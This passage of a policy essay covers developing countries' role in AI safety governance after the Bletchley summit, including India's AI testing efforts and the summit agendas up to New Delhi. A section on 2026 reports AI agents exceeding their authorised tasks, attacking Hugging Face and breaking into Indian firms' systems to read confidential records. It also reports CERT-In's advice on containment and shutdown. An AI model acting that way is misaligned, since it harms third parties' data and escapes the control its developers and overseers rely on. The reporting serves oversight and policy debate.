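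The ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026, according to *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article the Hindustan Times published that October. The article argues that because no Indian body is dedicated to testing the models released to Indian users, nobody can independently check whether they are safe in Indian languages and settings. It also warns that India could end up following standards written by others, which is what critics of the small testing group at Bletchley had feared.

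India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, opened a "war room" in July 2026 for testing AI models and finding weaknesses, as Aryan reported in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (2026). The IT ministry estimated that the models CERT-In was using had 60 to 70 per cent of the capability of the best. Indian agencies had briefly had access to a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, until the United States restricted foreigners' use of it. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, called the work a "dry run" for when access returned.

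In 2023, "access" sounded like a plea about development. It now has a security meaning as well, because an agency can't find out what a frontier model might do to Indian banks or power stations if it isn't allowed to use the model.

Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes when it began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Philip Thigo represented Kenya, the only African member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Unlike Kenya, they had all been in the testing group at Bletchley. Germany and Italy had also been in that group but weren't members of the network. India has an institute but isn't a member.

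Thigo told the meeting that the network should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", Kenya News Agency reported. He made this request from within a body that works on testing, which no minister from the eight governments could do in 2023.

Kenya's membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes doesn't prove that it can test AI systems. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as institutes "and government mandated offices", and it is unclear whether Kenya has a working institute. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guide to good practice in testing that year, and describes three papers on open questions by members Singapore, Canada and France. The lack of a Kenyan paper among them is only weak evidence that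 Kenya can't do testing, since most of the richer members didn't write one either.

Kenya has also been active at the UN. Orwongo reported in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (2026) that it helped to establish the UN's scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. (He also credits Kenya with leading the negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact alongside Sweden, but Sweden's partner in that job was Zambia.)

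In Brazil, an AI safety institute is still only a proposal, and it came from outside the government. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, wrote it with support from CEBRI, a foreign policy think tank, and some funding from Microsoft. ITS Rio wants an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" that would advise and do research but not regulate, and that neither the state nor business would control alone. It included "opportunities" in the name partly because of a growing worry that talk of existential threats exaggerates the risks and undervalues the technology. Brazil's national metrology institute already does research on the safety and reliability of AI.

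Nigeria's plan is less technical. Bosun Tijani, still the minister, has proposed a National AI Trust, separate from the government, to guide how the country adopts AI, invests in it and innovates responsibly. At a two-day meeting in London to design the trust, he argued that "we need participation beyond the US and the West", according to Warwick Business School, which hosted the event. The remark is a more direct demand for a say than his call for inclusive development at Bletchley. He presented the trust mainly as a way to make Nigeria competitive, and the school's account includes nothing about testing models or severe risk.

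### India and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Agents are AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Other cases followed, and they forced India to take a position on what to do about AI systems that exceed their instructions, a question Chandrasekhar had not addressed at Bletchley.

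In its first response, in late September, the Indian government saw no reason to slow its AI efforts, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), which also describes a debate over whether India needed binding rules. In the newspaper article *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to Bengio's panel, and Joshi blamed unchecked training runs for the agents' behaviour and called for independent checks and tiered rules on access. Ravindran was writing as an academic, so these proposals aren't Indian policy.

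On 15 October CERT-In announced that several AI developers had told it of models that broke into the live systems of Indian organisations during testing. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) calls the announcement India's first official account of this kind. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* explains that the models went beyond their authorised tasks and read business records containing personal and confidential information. They got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as passwords left in public code.

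None of the organisations knew about the breaches until the developers found them in their own reviews and chose to report them. CERT-In didn't name the developers, the models or the victims.

CERT-In advised developers to use network controls, instead of relying on instructions to the model, to cut test systems off from everything an agent doesn't need. It also said that an agent that strays into someone else's system should shut down automatically, and that an independent person should have the power to stop it. These are practical measures for keeping AI under human control, a subject missing from every surviving text by the eight governments at Bletchley. The breaches were much less serious than the loss of control Britain had described, and nothing suggests that anyone was unable to stop the agents. CERT-In also reported a case of misuse, in which criminals were using freely available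 AI tools to attack Indian organisations for money.

Earlier in October, Vaishnaw had said that India was moving towards regulating AI. The Indian Express linked this to deepfakes, cyber security and officials' worries about AI agents. If a law follows, it could bring India closer to what Chandrasekhar wanted in 2023. The other seven governments may have responded differently to the summer's events.

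### Why the summits changed

By 2026 the summits gave much more attention to what ministers from the eight governments had asked for at Bletchley, though the ministers may not have caused this. Development moved up the agenda in 2024, while severe risk disappeared from the governments' main texts only later, and the two changes probably had different causes.

Inclusivity became one of the three priorities in Seoul while Joe Biden was still US president and Sunak still prime minister, so a change of government in either country can't explain it. Developing countries may have had some influence, since the subject had come up repeatedly at Bletchley and a host that wants more governments to sign has a reason to offer them something. But there seems to be no public evidence that any of the eight asked South Korea for this, and ministers from richer countries had also complained about inclusivity.

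None of the eight governments is known to have asked for severe risk to be dropped, and seven of them had recently endorsed the Seoul text. The pressure to drop it came more obviously from the United States after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In Paris his vice-president, J.D. Vance, spoke dismissively of "hand-wringing about safety". In New Delhi Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Brookings. The American safety institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, and the international network did the same in December 2025, according to the UK government. Britain had already renamed its own institute.

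American policy isn't a complete explanation either, since the United States refused to sign in Paris even though risk was less prominent there. It did endorse the New Delhi declaration, which India may have kept vague and voluntary partly to win American support, but this is a guess without the drafts.

Host governments had the most direct control over the summits' agendas. France and India wanted to promote their AI industries, which is hard to do at a summit about catastrophe. India's role as host is also the best argument that the eight governments had some influence, because it meant that one of them was setting the agenda by 2026.

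Yet India's own minister, Chandrasekhar, isn't known to have asked for this agenda in 2023. He wanted companies to be legally accountable, whereas the New Delhi declaration recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration's themes are closer to what Tijani, Uy and Patria talked about.

Brookings offers a simpler explanation, that much of the world wanted to share in AI and feared being shut out. That would explain both the ministers' remarks in 2023 and the New Delhi programme without the remarks having caused the programme. If the ministers had caused the change, more of their specific requests should have been met. Patria got the larger meeting he had asked for, with 90 countries endorsing the declaration, compared with 28 in 2023. But the New Delhi declaration, which his government endorsed, doesn't mention his main request, that companies pass their technology on to developing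 countries.
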